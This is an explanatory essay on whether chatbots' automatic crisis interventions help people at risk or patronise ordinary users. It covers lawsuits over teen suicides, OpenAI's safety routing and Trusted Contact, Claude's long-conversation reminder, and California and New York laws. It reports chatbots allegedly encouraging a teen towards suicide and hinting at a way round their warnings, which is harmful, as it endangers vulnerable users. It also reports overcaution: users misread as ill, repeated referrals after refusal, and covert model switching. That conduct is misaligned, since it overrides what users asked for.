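# Do chatbots' automatic crisis interventions help people at risk or treat ordinary users as ill?

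## What the interventions are and why companies added them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Meta AI now respond automatically when a user seems to be in distress. The responses range from showing a hotline number to alerting a parent. Bereaved families, clinicians, legislators, privacy advocates and users disagree about whether these interventions help people at risk or treat ordinary users as ill.

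Most of the measures depend on distress detection, in which software or the chatbot itself, through its training, estimates from the text whether a user may be in crisis. Detection usually leads to a crisis referral, meaning advice to contact a hotline, a clinician, an emergency service or a trusted person outside the chat. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has trained its models to direct people towards help since early 2023. Companies added most of the stronger measures after August 2025, and two deaths created much of the pressure to do so.

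### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, most of them built by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her son shortly before his death, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). Her lawyers also argued, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), that Character.AI had few ways, if any, to protect him or notify an adult about his conversations, a complaint that alerts to parents address.

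Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but the judge rejected the argument and let most of the claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. No jury ever considered whether the chatbot caused the death. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nothing suggests that they reopened it, and Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) still described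 the suit as settled that October, when Character.AI had just entered Chapter 11.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and coached him towards suicide, and that OpenAI rushed out the model he used, GPT-4o, at the expense of safety testing. They also allege that the company's systems detected how serious the conversations were, flagging 377 messages, but never ended the chat (Fortune, 2025). The parents want mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and software that automatically ends a conversation when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

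OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT did not cause it. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also said that, by Adam's own account, he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. In a passage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product, since its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

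Neither side has proved its account in court, but the two accounts overlap. If OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages and ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help over 100 times, then the software detected signs of risk. The two sides disagree about what should have happened next, and whether a crisis referral is enough when someone keeps ignoring it. Nearly everything OpenAI has added since goes beyond the referral in some way.

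The Raine case has not reached trial, and there is no sign yet of a trial date. In February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused all twelve until a single trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases, but Matthew Raine opposed it. The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October.

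### What ChatGPT reads, and what sets it off

OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to do so sooner. Some of the work was therefore already under way.

OpenAI trains the chatbot itself to recognize when someone may be at risk and to change its tone. It also uses separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check the chatbot's replies and block those that break its safety training. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in both. The classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a passage was, and the chatbot's training could become less reliable in a long exchange. ChatGPT might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide, then many messages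 later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This second weakness is serious because the people in both lawsuits had talked to chatbots at length.

Someone could also express suicidal intent in one chat and then open a new one, where an ambiguous question would look harmless. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries to address this in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can draw on that note in a later chat when a serious safety concern arises. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says they are rare and separate from the memory that personalizes ChatGPT.

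In OpenAI's own tests, the notes made safe replies more common in staged high-risk conversations, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats a person in a conversation that gives no cause for concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time", but it did not give a number of days or explain whether users can read or correct them.

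ChatGPT's response depends on what the system detects. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is trained to acknowledge the feeling and refer the person to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere. When someone asks for instructions, it should refuse and bring up local crisis resources. These can appear in a panel separate from the chatbot's reply, with the heading "Help is available" and the hotline's details. ChatGPT had both the trained reply and the panel in May 2026. OpenAI's published measures do not include automatically ending conversations, which the Raines asked for.

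Signs of acute distress can also trigger safety routing, which sends the message to a more cautious model than the one the user chose. OpenAI announced it on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. With the change, the router would send some sensitive conversations to the reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's stated reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained later that month that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. One chat can therefore contain replies from two models, and its manner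 can change without the user requesting it.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that OpenAI was using routing by late October 2025. It also reported wider access to hotlines and a large drop in replies that fell short of the company's standards. Routing is not on the list of safeguards OpenAI published in May 2026, so it is unclear whether routing still works the same way.

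Break reminders have a much simpler trigger, the length of the session. ChatGPT shows them to everyone during very long sessions, so a novelist on a deadline and a person in despair may get the same reminder. They are a type of wellbeing reminder (an unrequested suggestion to take a break, rest or seek support). They were already in place in August 2025, and OpenAI still listed them in May 2026.

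Since September 2025, parents have also been able to link their accounts with those of children aged 13 or over, through an email invitation. They can switch off features such as memory and chat history, and they receive a notification when the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *An update on our mental health-related work* that the alerts were operating. The alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* predicted that teenagers would be hard to persuade to do so.

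### Trusted Contact, step by step

Adults got their own version of the parental alert on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify a person the user has named in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one other adult in the ChatGPT settings. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.
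2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. Until then the feature is inactive. If the contact declines, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
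5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief email, text message or in-app notice. It explains in general terms that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert advice on how to do so. It includes no chat details and no transcript.

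The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Steps four and five are ordered so that the user sees the warning before any human has looked at the case. A false positive (a case in which the system treats someone as at risk who is not) therefore still produces the warning, even if the reviewers then decide against a notice. Their decision protects the contact from a needless alarm, but it does less for the user, who has already learned that the system flagged them as in danger and that OpenAI's staff may read the conversation. If the danger is real, though, it is better for the user to make the call themselves, and a warning that came only after the review would leave them less time to do so. OpenAI concedes that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

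Trusted Contact does not alert the emergency services. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but that it might refer imminent threats to other people.

### Claude, Character.AI and Meta AI

Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies mainly on a banner. A classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai, and when it flags one, the banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for their country. ThroughLine, a company that keeps a checked network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings. The classifier is deliberately broad. It flags possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act) and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so some fiction writers will see the banner when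 nothing is wrong.

Anthropic also shapes what Claude writes through training and through the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation begins. In long chats, its system has added more instructions, called the long-conversation reminder, which drew many of the complaints about being treated as ill. Anthropic's account of the banner dates from around the end of 2025, as do tests that suggest Claude may have the same weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted to. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations, although the tests differ in more than length. Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

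Character.AI was the first company to act and eventually took the strictest measures. In October 2024, the month Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm or suicide. It added parental controls in March 2025, and that October it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Its bankruptcy leaves these rules uncertain, since a buyer could revise them.

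In August 2025, after Reuters reported on what Meta's internal guidelines let chatbots say to children, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to guide them to expert resources instead. It also ruled out potentially inappropriate romantic conversation with them. Meta described these steps as interim, and it is unclear how much of the policy is still in place.

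The under-18 rules at both companies, unlike everything OpenAI and Anthropic built, depend on a user's age, or on age and topic together, and involve no estimate of whether a particular teenager is unwell. A 15-year-old writing a school essay on suicide prevention therefore loses the conversation, as does one in crisis.

### How far each measure intrudes

A hotline panel or banner is the least intrusive intervention. It adds a few lines that the user can ignore, and no friend or relative learns that it appeared. The trained reply with a crisis referral is only slightly more intrusive, although it can displace the answer the person wanted. Break reminders are about as mild. All of these can irritate or insult users, and someone who gets them every day may stop confiding in the chatbot or stop using it.

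Safety routing goes further because it overrides the user's choice of model. The user, who may have paid for that model, gets a different one because of a guess about their state of mind. Safety summaries go further still, because their mistakes can carry over into later chats rather than ending by the next message, as a routing mistake can. The age rules at Character.AI and Meta are hard to rank against these because they take away more than routing does but don't depend on a judgement about anyone's mental health.

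Alerts to another person are the most intrusive intervention, and they are irreversible. A mistaken alert may frighten a relative or reveal a struggle the user had chosen to keep private. Leaving out the transcript only partly helps, because the fact that self-harm came up is itself the sensitive part. With Trusted Contact, an adult consents by choosing the contact and can remove them later. Parental alerts rest on weaker consent from the teenager being monitored. Unlike an adult's friends, parents have a claim to be told, but if a teenager's distress has to do with home, the alert goes to people they may have been avoiding.

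## The case for intervening, and for requiring it by law

Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they have shared with nobody else. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 1.35 million people a week. Bereaved parents argue that a company that knows users are at risk must act, and that giving them a hotline number is not enough.

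### What the parents ask for

Sophie Rottenberg, Laura Reiley's daughter, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She had instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*. ChatGPT still recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

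The number was part of a six-step plan that also covered therapy, medication and coping strategies. Reiley told NPR that her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it was in bullet points. In RTÉ's *The real-life dangers of AI therapy*, she asked for a mechanism that alerts the authorities once someone moves from suicidal thoughts to a stated plan. She argued that a therapist would have some obligation to escalate at that point and that ChatGPT has none.

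Reiley did not sue, and she thinks chatbots can sometimes be useful. But she believes that without this one, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress. That is plausible but impossible to test, and Sophie's instructions suggest that she badly wanted to hide her distress from them.

The comparison with a therapist also has a weakness, because a therapist normally questions a patient before breaking a confidence. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chat log for NPR, said she would have asked when the thoughts came that day and what had happened just before. ChatGPT made no such assessment, so an automatic call to the authorities would be based on much less evidence than a therapist's call.

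In *Questions for the Record*, Matthew Raine (2025) told senators that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors at all, because such conversations "come at the expense of real humans who could intervene". He also disputes the impression left by OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed his son to help more than 100 times. By his account, many long exchanges about suicide contained no referral, the chatbot hinted at a way around its warnings, and the warnings eventually disappeared. Both accounts could be true, since a hundred referrals over months of heavy use would leave many conversations without one.

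His written testimony to the Senate, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), describes "cursory hotline resources" that appeared while the chatbot kept engaging with his son. OpenAI called neither the parents nor the authorities. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count presumably includes the referrals as well as the harmful replies, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

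Raine also argued that OpenAI could easily do what he asks. He told senators that ChatGPT already shuts down some politically sensitive conversations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September 2025 hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk even to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT talked to his son. His one request to OpenAI was to guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

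Megan Garcia told the same hearing that chatbots in their current form are unsafe for children, and asked for age verification that excludes everyone under 18. Her complaint, more basic than Raine's, was that the character never told her son Sewell that it was not human and that he needed to talk to someone who was. When a senator asked, she also agreed that parents should have a right to know if a child's conversations indicate danger.

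Ending a conversation can conflict with alerting a human. Once the chat ends, the system gets no more information about the danger, and the user may be alone. Raine assumes that a teenager in that position is more likely to reach a person who can help, but the teenager might open a different chatbot.

### What clinicians recommend

The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest US professional body for psychologists, agrees with much of the parents' account of the problem. Its chief of psychology, Mitch Prinstein, testified alongside them. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he asked Congress to require independent testing before release, protective default settings for young people, and a qualified human "in the loop" for high-stakes uses such as mental health care.

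In *Questions for the Record*, Prinstein (2025) wrote that when a system detects a crisis, it should go beyond a warning and immediately offer clear, direct links to crisis services run by humans. This is closer to the existing hotline panel than to anything Raine or Reiley wants, though he also asked for trained people to review and respond to high-risk cases. For parents, he proposed a dashboard that shows general patterns, such as unusually heavy use that week, without exposing what the child wrote.

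In November 2025, the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* called chatbots' ability to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable". The association wrote that developers must build in safeguards that detect and interrupt harmful conversations, including those about self-harm and disordered eating. It also wanted chatbots to nudge users to take breaks, and said psychologists should be involved throughout. The Jed Foundation, in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, welcomed the advisory as one of the clearest statements so far on the subject.

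Two passages in the advisory complicate the case for intervening. The APA recommended limiting chatbots' memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. OpenAI keeps safety summaries of earlier chats, which a company strictly following that advice couldn't do. The APA also acknowledged that a chatbot may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet for some young people, including those in unsafe homes, where an alert to a parent could backfire.

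In 2025, advocates had evidence that companies were missing obvious cases. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for children, told the Senate Judiciary Committee about tests in which testers posed as teenagers to talk to Meta AI. Even when the testers referred plainly to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Torney opposed any AI companions for minors.

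Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs contact with someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care. She suggested that a trained responder might join the conversation. This seems the most promising of the proposals, because it doesn't abandon the user or alert someone untrained. It would also be expensive at ChatGPT's scale, and users would have to accept a stranger joining a chat they thought was private. Anthropic's banner comes closest to this proposal, but the user has to choose to talk to someone.

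The APA, once only a critic, was among the organizations that advised OpenAI on Trusted Contact, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, argued in a supporting statement for the launch that social connection protects people in distress and that naming someone in advance makes it easier to reach out. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* announced wider joint work in August 2026. The association's harshest statements predate that announcement. Its later endorsements deserve a little more caution, although psychologists outside the partnership also make the argument about social connection.

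### Clinicians' doubts about Trusted Contact

An optional feature can help only the people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked whether ChatGPT makes users aware of Trusted Contact. She, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt to set it up, and a colleague who then opened a new account didn't see one either. When they asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, its first reply suggested they might be thinking of another app.

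OpenAI replied that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts, by which point the person is already in trouble. Wilcox said OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Better publicity would not change that belief, which gives them little reason to name a friend to receive a worrying message, and Lockman was not sure that a chatbot could persuade them otherwise. She still saw the feature as another opportunity for human connection.

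Wilcox had pointed out other gaps in August. A user can switch to an account with no contact, and a user whose chosen contact declines the invitation may become more distressed. She called the feature a small step in the right direction.

Whiteside was more positive. She found the set-up simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups that she and her colleagues ran earlier in 2026, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The participants belonged to peer support groups, so they had already opened up to someone. Trusted Contact may therefore be better suited to people who have begun to seek help than to someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who told no one.

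### OpenAI's evidence that its replies improved

In October 2025 OpenAI compared an update of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the August version. It estimated that replies falling short of its own standard were 65% to 80% less common with the update across several mental health subjects, and 65% less common for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many poor replies remained.

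Clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a sample of 630, they found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers. But across the subjects they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from tests that the company made deliberately hard and that a language model graded. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. Failures fell by a little under half in both categories.

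These results are for models that OpenAI has since replaced, and we can learn little from them about long conversations, which OpenAI had already acknowledged as a weak point. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer measures had increased safe replies by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the signs of risk were spread over several chats, but it again gave no starting scores.

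In all of these tests, a clinician or a grading model read what ChatGPT wrote and decided whether it met a standard. Nobody checked whether users called a hotline, told a friend or came to harm. A reply can meet the standard and still not help if the user scrolls past the hotline number. The tests also concentrated on high-risk conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often the updated model treated users as at risk when they were not.

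### What the laws require

Vaile Wright, who leads work on health care innovation at the APA, told NPR that regulation should find errors before a product reaches the public, but chatbots' harms are being discovered while people use them. Congress has debated several bills on the subject, but California and New York acted first.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. The statute defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Character.AI clearly fits the definition. ChatGPT and Claude probably do too, because people use them for so much besides work, but the wording is open to dispute.

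Operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

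From July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must state how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. It must not include information that identifies users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

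New York's law took effect two months earlier, in November 2025, and covers a narrower set of products. It defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

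Both laws require companies to give crisis referrals, but neither requires them to end a conversation or alert another person. ChatGPT was already giving these referrals when Adam and Sophie used it, and Raine and Reiley consider them too little. California's law also requires companies to prevent self-harm content, which comes closer to addressing what the Raines say went wrong.

Other legislators have gone further or are trying to. In February 2026, Oregon's senators heard testimony on SB 1546, a bill on AI companions, which the independent researcher McLean supported in *Written Testimony* (2026). In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. The Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, urged Senate leaders to advance tough protections before a committee session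 on the bill in April 2026, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced a separate proposal, the CHATBOT Act. Senator Richard Durbin's AI LEAD Act would instead let people sue AI companies in federal court for harms their systems cause.

### Whether liability rewards false alarms

The main objection to these laws is that they give companies a reason to intervene too often. A company that misses a person in danger may face a wrongful death suit, while one that shows a hotline number to a grieving widow risks a complaint at most. Under California's law, a company can owe $1,000 or more for a missing referral but nothing for a needless one. The annual reports will count how many referrals a company issued but not how many recipients were at risk, so a company could double its total by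 catching more real cases or by bothering more people who are fine. OpenAI already accepts some false positives in order to find people in danger, and liability gives it a reason to accept more.

Senators have mostly replied to different complaints, that safeguards are too hard to build or that parents should supervise their children better. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared chatbots to a car with defective brakes, for which nobody would blame the driver. Durbin argued that companies will change their conduct once it costs them money. He is probably right, but the objection rests on the same premise, because companies will make whatever changes reduce their costs.

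A better reply is that the state laws require so little. New York requires only reasonable efforts, and the mandatory intervention in both states is a referral that the user can ignore. If a chatbot intervenes unnecessarily, the user gets an unwanted phone number. This defence is weaker for stronger interventions, and it would not cover the alerts to authorities that Reiley wants. Companies defending lawsuits like the Raines' also have reason to do more than the statutes require.

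Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other harms. In his veto message, Newsom warned that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these tools, a result Garcia would have wanted.

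One mother, who testified as Jane Doe about a son who survived, told senators that adding seat belts had not stopped innovation in cars. Seat belts are a small burden to the many drivers who never crash, and the comparison works for chatbots only if an unneeded intervention burdens the user about as little.

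## The case that they treat ordinary users as ill

For many users, an unneeded intervention is more than a minor inconvenience. Some complain that a chatbot mistook ordinary work or sadness for a symptom. Others object that a company overrode their choice of model, or that it monitors private conversations at all. More accurate distress detection would address only the first complaint, because people who want to choose their own model or talk unobserved would have just as much reason to object to a detector that never made mistakes.

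### Claude's long-conversation reminder

Much of the anger about chatbots misreading users concerns the long-conversation reminder that Anthropic's system adds to Claude's chats. The copies users have posted online are unverified, but Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes several passages with the same wording.

Most of the text's eight paragraphs are about style and honesty. They tell Claude not to open with praise, to avoid emojis unless the user has used them, and to point out flaws in dubious theories instead of validating them. Another paragraph tells Claude to look for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality, and to raise any concerns openly. Claude can also suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It should stay alert for these signs "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking".

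According to users, the length of the chat triggered the reminder, rather than any sign of distress. Fitzgerald reports that it appeared whatever the subject, including several times while he was writing his article. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post partly in the voice of an AI persona, adds that a classifier could also trigger it. The post quotes a leaked system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, according to which the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. That aim is reasonable, since Claude did worse in long test conversations about suicide than on single messages, but the length of a chat is very weak evidence that a particular user is ill.

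The reminder would explain why Claude's tone changed in the middle of ordinary work. Someone well into editing a novel might find that Claude stopped giving compliments and became more critical, just as it received instructions to look for psychosis. Users who opened Claude's reasoning could read those instructions as they arrived. Fitzgerald compares this to hearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter, over an intercom, that a customer has stayed too long and needs watching. One user he quotes said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

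Fitzgerald's essay is a polemic, and it offers little evidence beyond such reports that the reminder causes psychological harm. His main remedy, making safety instructions work invisibly, is also doubtful. If Anthropic only hid the text, Claude's replies would be just as cold and the user would no longer know why.

The complaints date from at least September 2025. Codependent AI reports, second-hand, that Anthropic toned the reminder down considerably after a petition late that year, and that it was still appearing in April 2026. Anthropic does not seem to have announced introducing, changing or withdrawing it. The company's account of its wellbeing safeguards, from around the end of 2025, does not mention it. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of Claude's core instructions and notes that other chats use unpublished versions, so outsiders can't use it to check the reminder's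 history.

If the leaked prompt is genuine, Anthropic may have acted on some of the criticism. The prompt repeats the passage on mania and psychosis almost word for word, but adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality.

Anthropic drew similar criticism in October 2025, when it gave Claude a memory of earlier chats and, with it, instructions to watch for "dependency indicators". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, these included a user saying that talking to Claude helps. He thought people with a real problem were unlikely to put it that way, and that Anthropic should use a separate classifier if it had to check for dependency at all. He conceded that critics tend to exaggerate the importance of such decisions and that insiders may know more than he does.

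### Advice to sleep and to take a breath

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by May 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to bed. One person got this advice for the third time in a night, and another often got it at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found it thoughtful, and others found it irritating. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

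Nobody has established the cause. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or ending the chat because it was nearing the limit of what Claude can process at once. If any of these explanations is right, the advice probably had little to do with detecting distress. But users can't tell, and someone Claude tells to go to bed in the morning may take its next wellbeing reminder less seriously.

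In July 2026 Anthropic added break reminders and quiet hours that users can set for themselves, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A reminder someone has asked for is unlikely to insult them, but it won't reach a person who never thinks to turn it on.

Users complained about GPT-5.2 Instant, the ChatGPT version most people were using in early 2026, because it told them to take a breath and assured them that they weren't broken. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that people felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and the chatbot assumed they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

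When OpenAI released a replacement on 3 March 2026, its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that the older model could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". This is the plainest concession in the dispute, because OpenAI treated the misreading as a fault in its model rather than oversensitivity in its users.

OpenAI's example was a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 began by telling the user they weren't broken, although nothing in the question suggested they thought they were. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3's reply as an improvement, and it got to the subject faster. But it still reassured the user that people who struggle to date there don't usually have something wrong with them, and later added, "You might not be the problem."

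In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless messages on subjects such as suicide prevention research. This is some evidence that Claude rarely misreads a harmless request, and it should reassure researchers. But Anthropic counted refusals, and most of the complaints are about tone. Anthropic also used single messages without the system prompt, so the result doesn't show what the long-conversation reminder did.

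### The protest against safety routing

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users protested that some of their messages were going to a model they had not chosen. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley wrote that the switch could happen when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI's announcement at the start of the month had given acute distress as its example. As The Decoder pointed out, Turley's description was much wider. It covers many conversations that are emotional but not dangerous.

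The Decoder also described one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model, as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness. Other users confirmed similar results, although these informal tests can't establish how often this happened.

In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and argued that adults deserve to choose the model that fits their own "risk tolerance". Users couldn't turn routing off, and ChatGPT didn't notify them when it happened. Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

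OpenAI could easily have avoided the secrecy by labelling each switch between models as it happened. Some users would have taken the label as a sign that ChatGPT was treating them as fragile, much as Claude's users resented their reminder, but they would at least have known which model was answering.

Whether users should be able to turn off routing to a stricter model is a harder question. An adult who pays for a model has a strong claim to use it for editing a novel or for grieving. That claim is weaker in a real crisis, because the stricter model is probably safer and someone who turned routing off while well would still have it off when the crisis came. Chatbots can also override users in smaller ways. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), they repeated a crisis referral in about half of the test conversations after the user had declined it and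 changed the subject.

OpenAI made some concessions on users' choices, though not on routing itself. It had brought GPT-4o back for paying users after an outcry in August 2025. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend for users who wanted that, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The protest was larger when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February.

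In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts that 6,270 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. In 21% of the 27,560 posts containing a specific demand, users opposed routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's behaviour. In about 20% they asked for more control, and in 13% they objected to stigma, such as portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. These percentages are rough because a small OpenAI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it identified their demands.

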